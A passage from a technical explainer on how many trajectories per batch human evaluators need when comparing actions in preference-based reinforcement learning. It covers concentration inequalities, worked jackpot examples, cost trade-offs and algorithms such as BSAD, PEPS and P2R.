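The lemma's batch size can also depend on outcomes that almost never happen. If the risky action had a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding a reward of 100, the expected reward, the variance and the winning chances would barely change. But D would rise from 10 to 100, which would raise the batch size from 3,951 trajectories to about 395,000.

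Bernstein's inequality, one of several that Sergei Bernstein published in the 1920s and 1930s, does use the variance. It gives

P(wrong verdict) ≤ e^(−MΔ² / (2σ² + 2bΔ/3)),

where b is the furthest that a single reward difference can fall below its expected value. When the gap is small, the term with b hardly matters, and the batch size grows with σ²/Δ² instead of D²/Δ². In the example, the reward difference is never lower than −0.5, which is 0.95 below its expected value of 0.45. With b = 0.95, Bernstein's inequality guarantees a majority at 57 trajectories. Someone who knows the variance but otherwise only that rewards lie between 0 and 10 has to allow for b = 10.45, and needs 67. Either way, about 60 trajectories replace the 685 of the original bound.

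*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) gives a rule for estimating how much smaller the batch can be when the bound uses the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large sample, a confidence interval that uses the variance is about 2σ times as wide as Hoeffding's, where σ is the standard deviation. If an ordinary run of the risky action counts as 0 and a jackpot as 1, σ is 0.3, so the interval is 0.6 times as wide and the batch can be 0.6² = 0.36 times as large. Hoeffding's inequality requires 155 trajectories with the exact range of the reward difference, 9.5, so the smaller batch would be about 56.

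The makers usually do not know the variance. If a machine scores every trajectory, they can estimate the variance from the scores and use an "empirical" version of Bernstein's inequality, which includes an allowance for errors in the estimate. According to *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, this can tighten the bounds significantly when a policy is reliable and its results vary little. Makers who rely on human comparisons have no scores. They learn only which batch the evaluator prefers, and one such answer contains almost no information about how much single trajectories vary. They would have to estimate the variance another way, such as by running a small trial in which people rate trajectories on a numerical scale.

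A small trial can also miss the outcomes that matter. Twenty runs of the risky action contain no jackpot 12% of the time, and the makers would then estimate the action's variance as zero. The extra allowance in the empirical inequality protects against this, but the allowance is large when there are few runs, and *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* reports that the inequality performs poorly on small samples.

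### How much a bare majority needs

Fifty-seven trajectories is still far more than the seven needed to give the risky action a majority. Even the sharpest bound of the same exponential type, which uses the full distribution of the rewards, requires 47. These bounds start at 100% for an empty batch and have to fall to 50%, so they are poor at showing that an error is just under one half, although they work well when the error is small.

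The bell curve makes it easier to prove that the best action wins a majority of comparisons. If the average of the reward differences followed a bell curve exactly, the best action would win more than half of the comparisons at every batch size, because the curve is symmetric around Δ, which is above zero. The best action can lose its majority only because the real distribution deviates from the bell curve, and that deviation shrinks as the batch grows.

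The Berry–Esseen inequality says how fast. For M independent values with the same distribution, the bell curve misstates the chance of falling below any given level by at most

C × β / √M,

where β is the average cubed distance from the expected value, divided by σ³. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, proved that C = 0.4748 is large enough. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) gives her later value of 0.469 as the best known. There is little left to gain, because Esseen showed in 1956 that C can't be lower than 0.4097.

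We can combine this inequality with Bernstein's to derive a batch size that guarantees a majority. Zhang and colleagues' paper does not include this derivation, so we give every step below.

Measured in standard deviations, the expected average lies Δ√M/σ above zero. As long as this is no more than one standard deviation, the bell curve gives the best action a winning chance of at least 0.5 + 0.34 × Δ√M/σ. No reward difference can lie further than 2D from its expected value, so β is at most 2D/σ, and the Berry–Esseen inequality takes away at most 0.475 × 2D/(σ√M). The best action keeps its majority if

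0.34 × Δ√M/σ > 0.95 × D/(σ√M).

The standard deviation appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves M > 2.8 × D/Δ.

For larger batches, where the average is more than one standard deviation above zero, the bell curve gives the best action a margin of at least 0.34. The inequality takes away less than that if σ² is greater than 2.8 × DΔ. If σ² is smaller, Bernstein's inequality with b = 2D does the job, since it guarantees a majority once M exceeds 4.8 × D/Δ. Rounded up, the result for all cases is that

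M ≥ 5D/Δ

is enough for the best action to win more than half of its comparisons.

We can check this against the two versions of the example. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives 112 trajectories, the true number is 7, and the lemma requires 3,951. At ε = 0.9, the formula gives 556, the risky action has a lasting majority from 67, and the lemma requires 98,766. The formula gives a large enough batch in both cases. With D = 10 and ε close to 1, the lasting majority starts at roughly 0.6 × D/Δ, so no general guarantee can grow more slowly than D/Δ, which is the rate at which the formula grows.

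Buhler and colleagues give a formula for dice with equal averages that helps explain why the batch size M needed for a majority grows with 1/Δ and not with 1/Δ². It splits the main departure from the bell curve into two parts. One comes from skewness, the lopsidedness of the distribution, and the other from rewards that come in fixed steps, such as the 9.5 that separates a jackpot from an ordinary run. Both parts shrink in proportion to 1/√M. If the averages differ, the better action's lead grows in proportion to √M, so it exceeds the departure once M reaches some multiple of 1/Δ. The steps also cause the rises and drops in the winning chance.

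### Majority or reliable verdict

A best action that wins 52% of comparisons is a Condorcet winner, but any one verdict is still almost a coin toss, and the makers would have to ask about 3,000 questions to detect such a small lead with Hoeffding's formula. If they want to trust a single verdict, the chance variation in the batch average has to be small compared with the gap. The average has a standard deviation of σ/√M. To keep errors below 1.8%, the gap should be about 2.1 times as large, which requires

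M ≈ 4.4 × σ²/Δ².

In the example, σ²/Δ² is 40, and the formula gives 175 trajectories. An exact calculation gives 173.

| Argument | What it uses | Batch for a majority | Batch for at most 1.8% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, as in Lemma 1 | Reward range of 10 | 685 | 3,951 |
| Hoeffding, without pairing | Reward range of 10 | 343 | 1,976 |
| Hoeffding, exact range | Range of the difference, 9.5 | 155 | 892 |
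| Bernstein | Variance of 8.1, and b = 0.95 | 57 | 327 |
| Berry–Esseen | Variance and β | 18 | 3,302 |
| Exact calculation | Full distribution of rewards | 7 | 173 |

The figures in the Berry–Esseen row come from a sharper version of the inequality that Shevtsova also proves, with the example's own β of 2.7 instead of the general limit. The inequality works well for a majority but very badly for a reliable verdict, because its error term shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Bringing that term alone down to 1.8% takes 3,302 trajectories. Bernstein's inequality works better for reliable verdicts, where it requires about twice the exact number.

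### When one trajectory is enough

The batch size in Lemma 1 is sufficient but not necessary. For the careful grip and the quick grip on the table-clearing robot, D is five cups and Δ is one cup, so the lemma gives a batch size of 200 trajectories a side. But the exact evaluator prefers the careful grip in 75% of single comparisons.

The best action wins a majority of comparisons at M = 1 because the reward difference is spread symmetrically around the value gap Δ. For the two grips, the difference is −1, +1 or +3 cups, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the gap is +1. A symmetric difference is as likely to be above Δ as below it, and the best action wins all the cases above Δ and some of those below. This gives it a majority however small the gap and however large the variance.

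The one exception is when the difference never lies strictly between 0 and 2Δ, in which case the best action wins no more than half of single comparisons. For example, if the difference is equally likely to be +5.45 or −4.55, it averages 0.45, but the best action wins exactly half the time. With a batch of two, it wins 75% of the time, because one good result and one bad one still leave it ahead.

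The difference in reward between two independent trajectories can be symmetric even if each action's rewards are not. If the two reward distributions have the same shape and one is shifted upwards by Δ, the difference is symmetric around Δ. For example, if two language models each write one superb answer in ten and one model is slightly better throughout, single comparisons will favour the better model on average. They can favour the wrong action on average when the distributions have different shapes, such as when one action is a gamble and the other gives a steady reward.

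Even then, a small batch can be enough. If the risky action's ordinary runs returned 1.1 instead of 0.5, it would beat the steady action every time, and comparing one trajectory from each would always favour the better action. The lemma would still give a batch size of 817, and the estimate based on σ²/Δ² would give about 32, because both count the variance from jackpots, which here only make the risky action's wins larger.

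Makers who suspect that one action has rare successes or rare accidents can ask the evaluator to compare the same two actions at two very different batch sizes. If the preferred action changes, and there are enough answers to rule out chance, at least one batch size is misleading. Agreement between two small batch sizes is much weaker evidence, because both can favour the wrong action, as batches of two and four trajectories did in Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

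## Larger batches or more questions

A larger batch makes each answer more reliable but takes longer to read, so the makers have to divide the evaluator's time between bigger batches and more questions. Let g_M be the probability gap at batch size M, which means that the better action wins a comparison of two batches with probability 1/2 + g_M. Hoeffding's formula then asks for

n = ln(1/δ) / (2g_M²)

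questions. The evaluator reads 2M trajectories for each one, so the total reading is

2M × n = M · ln(1/δ) / g_M².

A larger batch raises M, but it usually raises g_M too, so the total can rise or fall. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for a single situation contains the same ratio, M/g_M².

### The jackpot example, batch by batch

Take again the risky action, which pays 10 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, and the steady action, which always pays 1. At δ = 0.05, the formulas give these figures:

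| Batch size M | Risky action wins | Questions | Trajectories read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Less than half the time | No number is enough | – |
| 7 | 52.2% | 3,180 | 44,500 |
| 8 | 57.0% | 310 | 4,960 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 66 | 1,320 |
| 18 | 85.0% | 13 | 468 |
| 20 | 60.8% | 128 | 5,120 |
| 37 | 89.6% | 10 | 740 |
| 3,951 | Almost always | 6 | 47,400 |

Increasing the batch size M from 7 to 8 trajectories per side cuts the number of questions by a factor of ten, because it triples a very small probability gap and the formula squares that gap. The evaluator reads the least at M = 18. Increasing M to 20 multiplies the number of questions by ten, because one jackpot no longer outweighs the ordinary runs in the batch. At M = 3,951, the batch size from Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator reads a hundred times as much as at M = 18 and answers seven fewer questions.

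Zhang and colleagues' simulations, in which batches of two and four led their algorithm to the wrong action, show a similar pattern at larger batch sizes. Averaged over 100 runs, the number of trajectories the algorithm needed first fell and then rose as M grew. They attribute this to g_M rising sharply at first and then levelling off, after which the growth in M outweighs it. They don't state which ε they used, so the table can't be used to predict where the turning point should be. The simulated evaluator made no errors and compared batches of any size without effort, so the results show how many trajectories the robot has to generate, but not whether a person could judge such batches.

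### Where batch size hardly affects the reading

For many problems a simple formula replaces the table. If the average of M reward differences follows a bell curve, its expected value lies √M·Δ/σ standard deviations above zero. Near its centre the curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so a small lead gives

g_M ≈ √M · Δ / (σ√(2π)).

Putting this into Hoeffding's formula gives

n ≈ πσ² ln(1/δ) / (MΔ²)

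questions, and a total reading of

2M × n ≈ 2πσ² ln(1/δ) / Δ².

M has dropped out of the second formula. Doubling the batch halves the number of questions and leaves the reading where it was.

Suppose the reward differences follow a bell curve exactly and σ is 20 times the value gap. At δ = 0.05, the formula puts the reading at about 7,530 trajectories for any batch size, and Hoeffding's inequality with the exact g_M gives the following:

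| Batch size M | √M·Δ/σ | Better action wins | Questions | Trajectories read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52.0% | 3,768 | 7,536 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 54.0% | 945 | 7,560 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 59.9% | 154 | 7,700 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 41 | 8,200 |
| 400 | 1 | 84.1% | 13 | 10,400 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 97.7% | 7 | 22,400 |
| 6,400 | 4 | 99.997% | 6 | 76,800 |

Batching never reduces the amount of reading here, because single comparisons already favour the better action. In the jackpot example, larger batches greatly reduce it, up to M = 18, because small batches are misleading or nearly useless.

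In *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, Lau and Scarlett (2026) prove a similar result for a different application. Their learner estimates an average, such as the mean reading of a network of sensors, but receives only one bit at a time. If each sensor averages m measurements before it sends its bit, the number of bits needed falls by roughly a factor of m and the total number of measurements stays about the same. This holds until m reaches about σ²/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. Beyond that, larger batches no longer reduce the number of bits, so the total number of measurements grows in proportion to m.

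The π in the formulas also appears in the error bound for a statistical method called the median of means, which splits the data into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. The median of the batch differences is above zero exactly when the better action has won most of the comparisons, so a majority vote over batches gives the sign of a median of means. *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (2022) gives π as the best possible constant in the method's error bound. With numerical scores instead of verdicts, the makers could take an ordinary average, for which the constant is 2. One-bit answers therefore require π/2 times as much reading, or 57% more. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no scheme can avoid this increase if it estimates the mean of a normal distribution from one bit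 per sample.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula is reliable only while √M·Δ/σ is at most about 1, or M is at most about σ²/Δ². In the table this limit is M = 400, where the formula gives 9.4 questions but 13 are needed with the true g_M. Beyond the limit, the better action wins almost every comparison, so more reading adds little. The number of questions levels off at 2 ln(1/δ), which rounds up to six at δ = 0.05, while the amount of reading grows in proportion to M.

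This floor remains even without Hoeffding's inequality. A fair coin lands on a given side four times in a row with probability 1/16, and five times in a row with probability 1/32. Makers who rely only on the answers to show which action wins more often therefore need at least five answers, however large the batches.

Near-certain answers also give little information about the size of the gap. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) considers messages that report only whether a normally distributed value is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is two or more standard deviations from the mean, these messages are less than 15% as efficient as the values themselves for estimating the mean. A batch of 1,600 in the table meets this condition, because its average is two standard deviations above zero.

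Small batches can break the formula too, because a lopsided distribution needs some averaging before it resembles a bell curve. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives a limit for the median of means. With N pairs of trajectories in all, lopsidedness does no serious harm if the number of batches is at most (2/β)·√N, where β is the same quantity as in the Berry–Esseen inequality. Since N is n × M, the condition becomes

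n ≤ 4M/β².

In the jackpot example β is 2.7, so the number of questions should be no more than about half the batch size. The formula gives 376/M questions, which meets this condition only when M is at least 27. The upper limit σ²/Δ² is 40. Between these limits the formula can be very accurate. At M = 37 it predicts ten questions and 753 trajectories, and the table shows ten and 740. But it can still be wrong when rewards come in large steps. At M = 39, where the number of jackpots the risky action needs to win jumps to three, the true number of questions is 22.

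The range of batch sizes widens as the gap shrinks, because the lower limit grows with σ/Δ and the upper limit with (σ/Δ)². If the gap were a tenth as large and σ stayed the same, the formula would work for batch sizes from about 270 to 4,000. Hard problems, which need the most human work, therefore also allow the widest choice of batch size.

Lemma 1's batch size is far above this range. Using it means reading about 32D² ln(1/δ)/Δ² trajectories in total, which is 63 times the formula's figure in the jackpot example. Even for the most variable rewards possible, with σ² = D²/2, it is about ten times the formula's figure.

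### What the cheapest batch depends on

A question costs something even before the evaluator starts reading. Somebody has to prepare it, and the evaluator has to weigh the two sides and record a verdict. Let F be this fixed charge and c the charge for each trajectory read. One pair of actions then costs

n × (F + 2Mc).

For the bell-curve example, with c = 1, the totals are:

| Batch size M | F = 0 | F = 20 | F = 1,000 |
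|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,536 | 82,900 | 3,776,000 |
| 25 | 7,700 | 10,800 | 162,000 |
| 100 | 8,200 | 9,020 | 49,200 |
| 400 | 10,400 | 10,700 | 23,400 |
| 1,600 | 22,400 | 22,500 | 29,400 |
| 6,400 | 76,800 | 76,900 | 82,800 |

If reading accounts for nearly all of the cost, the best batch size is the one with the smallest M/g_M². This is one trajectory in the bell-curve example, although a batch of 100 costs only 9% more, and 18 trajectories in the jackpot example. If the fixed charge dominates, the makers should enlarge the batch until the number of questions has almost stopped falling. Increasing the batch size from 1,600 to 6,400 saves one question but adds more than 54,000 trajectories, which would be worthwhile only if the charge for one question were at least as high as the cost of reading all the added trajectories.

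Between these extremes, the best batch size follows from a small correction to the formula. As √M·Δ/σ approaches 1, the bell curve flattens and raises the number of questions by a factor of about 1 + MΔ²/(3σ²). With this factor included, the cost is proportional to

(F/M + 2c) × (1 + MΔ²/(3σ²)).

Multiplying out leaves two terms that change with M. One is F/M, which falls as the batch grows, and the other is 2cMΔ²/(3σ²), which rises. Their product doesn't depend on M, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

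M ≈ (σ/Δ) × √(3F/(2c)).

For σ = 20Δ and F = 20c, this gives a batch of about 110. The rule assumes that the batch is large enough for the bell curve to apply, and it becomes rough once its answer exceeds σ²/Δ². Under this rule, quadrupling the fixed charge only doubles the best batch size. The batch size doesn't need to be exact, since every listed batch from 25 to 400 in the F = 20 column costs at most 20% more than the cheapest.

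Makers who knew the winning chances exactly could use even fewer trajectories. In the jackpot example, one question comparing two batches of 89 takes 178 trajectories, and the answer is wrong slightly less than 5% of the time. Five questions with batches of 18 take 180 trajectories and give the wrong result 2.7% of the time. Both totals are well below the 468 in the table. But the makers can justify stopping after one answer only if they already know that batches of 89 are large enough, and that depends on the gap they are trying to measure.

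### Choosing a batch size before the gap is known

This circularity affects the theory as well as its use. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that M is "chosen large enough" for the best action to be the Condorcet winner, but Lemma 1 gives the required size only in terms of Δ_min, which is unknown. The algorithm's stopping rule can't detect batches that are too small.

Too large a batch makes people read more than necessary, but too small a batch can leave the makers confident in a wrong conclusion. With single trajectories in the jackpot example, ten answers are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to show at δ = 0.05 that the steady action wins most comparisons. This is correct, but the makers would be wrong to take it as evidence that the steady action's average reward is higher.

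*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the information in noiseless comparisons as ordinal, because they give the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are in value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this order does not generally determine which action is better when outcomes depend on chance. Comparing batches of outcomes also gives information about the distances, because one large gain in a batch can outweigh several small losses.

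A procedure that starts with small batches, enlarges them step by step and stops at the first clear verdict can choose the wrong action. In the jackpot example, it does so at M = 1. Lau and Scarlett use a step-by-step method when the required accuracy is unknown, halving the tolerated error in each round and keeping the last completed estimate. Each round needs at least about four times as much data as the one before, so the early rounds add only about a third to the data needed for the last. Each of their rounds estimates the average itself, with a valid margin of error, whereas a majority verdict on small batches has no such margin unless the makers know something about the rewards.

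If two actions differ in value by Δ and rewards span a range D, a batch of 5D/Δ or more guarantees a majority for the better action, by an argument that combines the Berry–Esseen and Bernstein inequalities. An action that wins most comparisons at batch size M therefore can't be worse than its rival by 5D/M or more, and calculating this bound requires knowing only the reward range and the batch size. With D = 10, the winner is at most 0.5 worse at M = 100. The margin is 5 at M = 10 and 50 at M = 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 10. One-bit verdicts on batches can therefore support the claim that an action is the best or close to it, and the makers have to decide how close is close enough.

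With a tolerance of 0.25, the batch size is 5 × 10/0.25 = 200, whatever the true gap. At this size, the risky action in the jackpot example wins about 99% of comparisons, and seven questions, using 2,800 trajectories in total, are enough to decide between the actions. That is six times the minimum in the table, but it requires no knowledge of the gap or the variance. Lemma 1 with the same tolerance in place of Δ_min would require 12,800 trajectories on each side of a comparison and more than 150,000 in total.

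A batch of this size guarantees only a bare majority, which could in principle take a very long time to detect. Doubling the batch to 10D divided by the tolerance prevents this. For any gap at least as large as the tolerance, the same inequalities then guarantee at least 60% of the lead that the bell curve predicts for a gap equal to the tolerance, provided the batch is no larger than σ² divided by the square of the tolerance. The number of questions is therefore at most about 2.7 times πσ² ln(1/δ)/(MΔ²), with the tolerance in place of Δ. The makers can use this limit to decide when to stop and call the two actions equivalent. If the problem is hard, the larger batch also adds little reading, so it is sensible to err on the large side.

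#### Pilots, guesses and fixed budgets

It is rarely worthwhile to measure the gap with a pilot in which people score trajectories numerically. In the jackpot example, makers would need about 615 scored pairs, or 1,230 trajectories, to measure the gap to within half its size with 95% confidence. That is more than twice the reading for the whole comparison at M = 18. A pilot is more useful for estimating σ.

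If the makers have only loose limits on σ, Lau and Scarlett's method for an unknown scale shows how much the uncertainty adds to the number of questions. Their learner starts with the largest plausible value and halves it repeatedly, computing for each guess an interval that should contain the average. When a new interval fails to overlap an earlier one, the learner stops and returns to the previous guess. If the largest plausible σ is 1,000 times the smallest, this takes at most 11 guesses, each with roughly the same number of questions. The method relies on intervals for the average, so it would not help if the learner received only majority verdicts.

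The makers can also start from a reading budget and leave both σ and Δ out of the design. *On the estimation of the mean of a random vector* (2016) sets the number of batches in a median of means at ln(1/δ), rounded up, and gives an error bound that depends on the variance. At δ = 0.05 this means three questions, each with a third of the budget. The guarantee is cautious and needs about 9,450 pairs, or 18,900 trajectories, to cover the jackpot example's gap of 0.45. With a smaller budget the three answers may still be right, but the makers couldn't tell from them that the guarantee no longer applies.

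#### Asking about amounts

The remaining option is to change the question so that the answers reflect how much better one outcome is. Lau and Scarlett's method uses *threshold queries*, which ask whether a value exceeds a stated amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, the makers can draw a random amount between 0 and 10 for each run and ask whether the run is worth more. A run worth 10 always gets a yes, and a run worth 1 gets a yes one time in ten, so the share of yeses multiplied by 10 estimates the average reward. The expected share is 14.5% for the risky action and 10% for the steady one, so the better action should get more yeses even without batches. By the normal approximation, telling the two apart at δ = 0.05 takes about 290 questions per action, with one trajectory in each question.

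Lau and Scarlett's full method is more efficient when the possible range is wide. It first locates the middle of the distribution by a kind of binary search, then divides the values around it into bands that double in width and draws random thresholds within each band. The number of samples it needs depends mainly on σ and only logarithmically on the range in which the average might lie. If only the variance is bounded, it needs more samples than a method that uses full numerical values, by a factor of order log(σ/ε), and they prove that no one-bit method can avoid this factor.

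Threshold queries require more of the evaluator, who must be able to judge whether a run is worth more than a given number, such as 3.7. People can count unbroken cups, but they may have no such scale for the quality of an essay or a conversation. Where a scale does exist, threshold queries have an advantage when the value gap is too small, because they give an inconclusive result, whereas comparisons of small batches can give a confident verdict for the wrong action.

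## From one pair of actions to a whole policy

The comparisons so far have involved a single situation. But a robot that clears five cups makes five decisions, and the best grip for each may depend on where the remaining cups stand. Suppose the robot distinguishes S = 20 situations at each of its H = 5 decisions and has A = 3 grips to choose from. A policy then consists of 20 × 5 = 100 choices of grip, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is far too many for people to compare in pairs. The makers can instead ask people to compare grips directly in one situation at a time, or they can use people's answers to estimate the rewards and have a computer choose the policy.

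### Working backwards from the last decision

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), finds the best grip for one situation at a time. It starts with the fifth and last decision, where no later choice can affect the result. Once it has found the best grip for all 20 situations at that decision, it moves back to the fourth and uses the grips it has already found whenever it reaches the fifth.

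The order matters because the value of a grip at the fourth decision depends on what the robot does next. If the robot makes the best possible choices from then on, the average reward of a batch is an unbiased estimate of the grip's value, and the makers again only have to compare two actions. The evaluator watches only the part of each run that starts at that decision. Both batches start from the same situation, which Zhang and colleagues think may make them easier to compare.

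Within one situation, a duel takes four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a candidate at random from the actions that could still be the best. An action drops out when the upper end of the confidence interval for its chance of winning falls below one half against any rival.
2. The robot takes the candidate action on its next M visits to the situation.
3. The algorithm picks as challenger the rival whose chance of beating the candidate has the highest upper limit, and the robot takes that action on the following M visits.
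4. The evaluator compares the two batches, and the algorithm updates its intervals.

This is a batched version of a dueling-bandit algorithm that Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014. A rival has a high upper limit if it has won often or been tested little, so the algorithm asks about the rivals most likely to beat the candidate. It settles on an action when the lower end of that action's interval has reached one half against every rival. It moves back to the previous decision only after settling on an action for every situation at the current one.

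The robot also has to reach these situations, but it doesn't yet have a good policy for the earlier decisions that lead to them. BSAD guides it with scores. Every action in every earlier situation starts with a score of 1, which falls as the robot uses that action, and the robot always takes the action with the highest score. The situations under study also have scores, which shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The algorithm passes these scores back to the actions that lead there, so the robot favors actions that lead to rarely visited situations. The scores let the algorithm work without a model of how actions lead from one situation to another.

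### How the trajectories add up

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem multiplies the number of visits a situation needs by the number of runs it takes to get one visit.

In one situation, the best action needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/g² comparisons to beat a rival, where g is the probability gap between them. Two inferior actions can also meet, because a candidate only has to be possibly the best. The number of such comparisons depends on how clearly each of the two would lose to the best action. There are about A²/2 pairs of actions, and each comparison uses 2M runs, so the situation needs on the order of

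A² · M · ln(1/δ) / g²

visits, where g is now the smallest gap in that situation. The A² is a worst case in which all rivals are equally close. The more detailed version of the bound lists the actions from the best to the worst and charges i/g_i² for the action in place i. With ten actions, one close rival at g = 0.1 and eight distant ones at g = 0.4, this comes to 525, while A²/g² is 10,000.

Let p be the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given situation. No method can get there more than once in 1/p runs on average. For BSAD's exploration, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of order S · A · h²/p² runs per visit at decision number h. They multiply this by the visits needed and add up the decisions from 1 to H. Since the squares of these numbers sum to about H³/3, the total number of trajectories is at most of the order of

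S · A³ · H³ · M · ln(1/δ) / (g² · p²),

where g and p are the smallest values anywhere in the problem. If the makers use the batch size from Lemma 1, g is at least 0.48 and M is proportional to D²/Δ_min², so the bound becomes

S · A³ · H³ · D² · ln(1/δ) / (Δ_min² · p²).

Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier RLHF algorithm with an instance-dependent bound. The proof that BSAD returns the right policy also works backwards, from the last decision to the first. With probability close to 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains the true winning chance throughout. When that happens, no inferior action can meet the stopping rule, so the algorithm never bases an earlier decision on a mistake in a later one.

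### From trajectories to questions

With one question for every 2M trajectories, a single situation takes on the order of A² ln(1/δ)/g² questions. At Lemma 1's batch size, g is nearly constant, so the number of questions depends on the value gap only through a logarithm. The amount a person has to read still depends heavily on the gap, because each question now contains 16D²/Δ_min² trajectories.

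For the robot, D is five cups. After k runs and n comparisons of two grips, BSAD's confidence interval extends √(ln(SAHk/δ)/n) to either side of the observed share of wins, if we set an unspecified constant in the formula to 1, which is enough for Hoeffding's inequality. Even if every answer is correct, the lower end reaches one half only when n is at least 4 ln(SAHk/δ). At δ = 0.05, this gives the following minimum figures, assuming that the robot reaches all situations equally often and that inferior grips never meet:

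| Smallest value gap | Batch size M | Questions per situation | Questions in all | Runs watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cups | 800 | 196 | 19,600 | 31 million |
| 0.25 cups | 3,200 | 208 | 20,800 | 133 million |

Halving the gap increases the number of questions by 6% and quadruples the amount of reading. The 196 questions are split evenly, with 98 for each of the best grip's two rivals. Six answers are enough to settle a single pair at this batch size. The other 92 questions per rival are needed for a guarantee that covers all 100 situations, every pair of grips and every check of the results.

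At each decision, BSAD keeps asking about situations it has already settled until it has settled the slowest one. The makers can skip these extra questions without affecting exploration, which depends only on how often the robot visits a situation. The total number of questions is then at most on the order of S · H · A² ln(1/δ)/g², without the extra factors for exploration.

The makers can save more questions by using Δ_min, which they must already have a figure for if they use Lemma 1's batch size. That figure lets them count on the best grip to win at least 98% of its comparisons, so they can hold a knockout tournament with a fixed number of questions per duel. Two grips meet, and the winner meets the third. A wrong result between two inferior grips does no harm, and the best grip has to survive at most two duels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18 questions per duel keep the chance of choosing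 an inferior grip in any of the 100 situations below 5%. That makes 36 questions per situation and 3,600 in all. With more grips, the number of duels grows in proportion to A instead of A².

### Many actions and the order among them

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), also works backwards and runs a dueling-bandit algorithm in every situation. To reach a given situation, it gives the robot an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. The bound on the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to A, but this result depends on two assumptions about people's preferences.

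The assumption about rewards is that a policy with a higher expected reward wins more than half of single comparisons, and that its win rate exceeds one half by an amount at least proportional to the difference in value. The jackpot example violates this assumption because the better action loses most single comparisons. Xu and colleagues prove that the assumption holds if the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward. It also holds if the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result and the better trajectory wins with a fixed probability above one half.

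The other assumption is about how the actions are ordered. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) defines *strong stochastic transitivity* as the condition that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of the two margins. Under this condition, the bandit algorithm OPT-Maximize finds a nearly best action with a number of comparisons proportional to A. Xu and colleagues use OPT-Maximize inside PEPS. The version of PEPS that needs fewer robot steps uses the bandit algorithm Beat-the-Mean instead. Beat-the-Mean also requires the *stochastic triangle inequality*, which says that the margin of a over c can't exceed the sum of the margins of a over b and b over c.

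BSAD needs neither condition. It needs only a Condorcet winner in each situation, which sufficiently large batches provide if people judge by average reward. If they judge some other way, there may be no such winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives MSLR-WEB10k, a public collection of web-search data, as a real example. The paper studies learners that choose several options at once and observe which wins. It covers both fixed preferences and preferences that change arbitrarily, but only for one decision at a time.

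A common substitute is the *Borda winner*, the option with the best chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. It always exists, but finding it can take many comparisons. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) prove that when one of K options leads the rest by a gap b in this average chance, regret grows as K/b², up to logarithms, whereas ordinary bandits with numerical rewards achieve K/b. Identifying the Borda winner may require comparisons against a very poor option, so the learner has to keep trying options it already knows to be bad.

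Another substitute is the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that may choose at random and wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. It also always exists. But neither concept fixes the problem with single comparisons in the jackpot example. With only two actions, the steady one is both the Borda winner and the von Neumann winner, although its expected reward is lower.

### Leaving the averaging to a computer

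Reward inference does not need a batch of comparisons for every trajectory. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes a preference-to-reward interface, P2R, which supplies an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with numerical rewards. P2R keeps one fixed reference trajectory and the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, P2R checks how much these functions differ on the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If they nearly agree, P2R returns that difference without requesting any comparisons. Otherwise, it requests m comparisons of the new trajectory with the reference and applies the inverse of the link function to convert the share of wins into a difference in reward.

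Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model with differences in reward divided by 5, and the reference is a run of the steady action. A jackpot then wins 86% of comparisons with the reference, and an ordinary run of the risky action wins 47.5%. Reversing the logistic curve gives leads of +9 and −0.5. The robot can record how often it reaches each outcome without anybody watching, so the computer works out

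0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

which is the value gap. The people only ever compared single runs.

It takes about 1,100 answers on each of the two pairings to be 95% sure that the gap is above zero, by the normal approximation. The answers also have to be independent, which is unlikely if one person judges the same pair repeatedly. Wang and colleagues, discussing rankings of many items, also call it improbable that one evaluator would rank several copies of the same two items independently.

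The calculation works only because people make mistakes in a known way. An exact evaluator's answers don't depend on the size of a lead, and Wang and colleagues prove that with such an evaluator the best policy can be impossible to determine. They prove the same for an unknown link function, even one with only two possible forms. In the example, suppose a lead of 4, not 9, produces the 86%, while a deficit of 0.5 still produces the 47.5%. The same answers would then give 0.1 × 4 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the steady action would be better. Comparing batches directly doesn't require the makers to know the link function, but it does require someone to read the batches.

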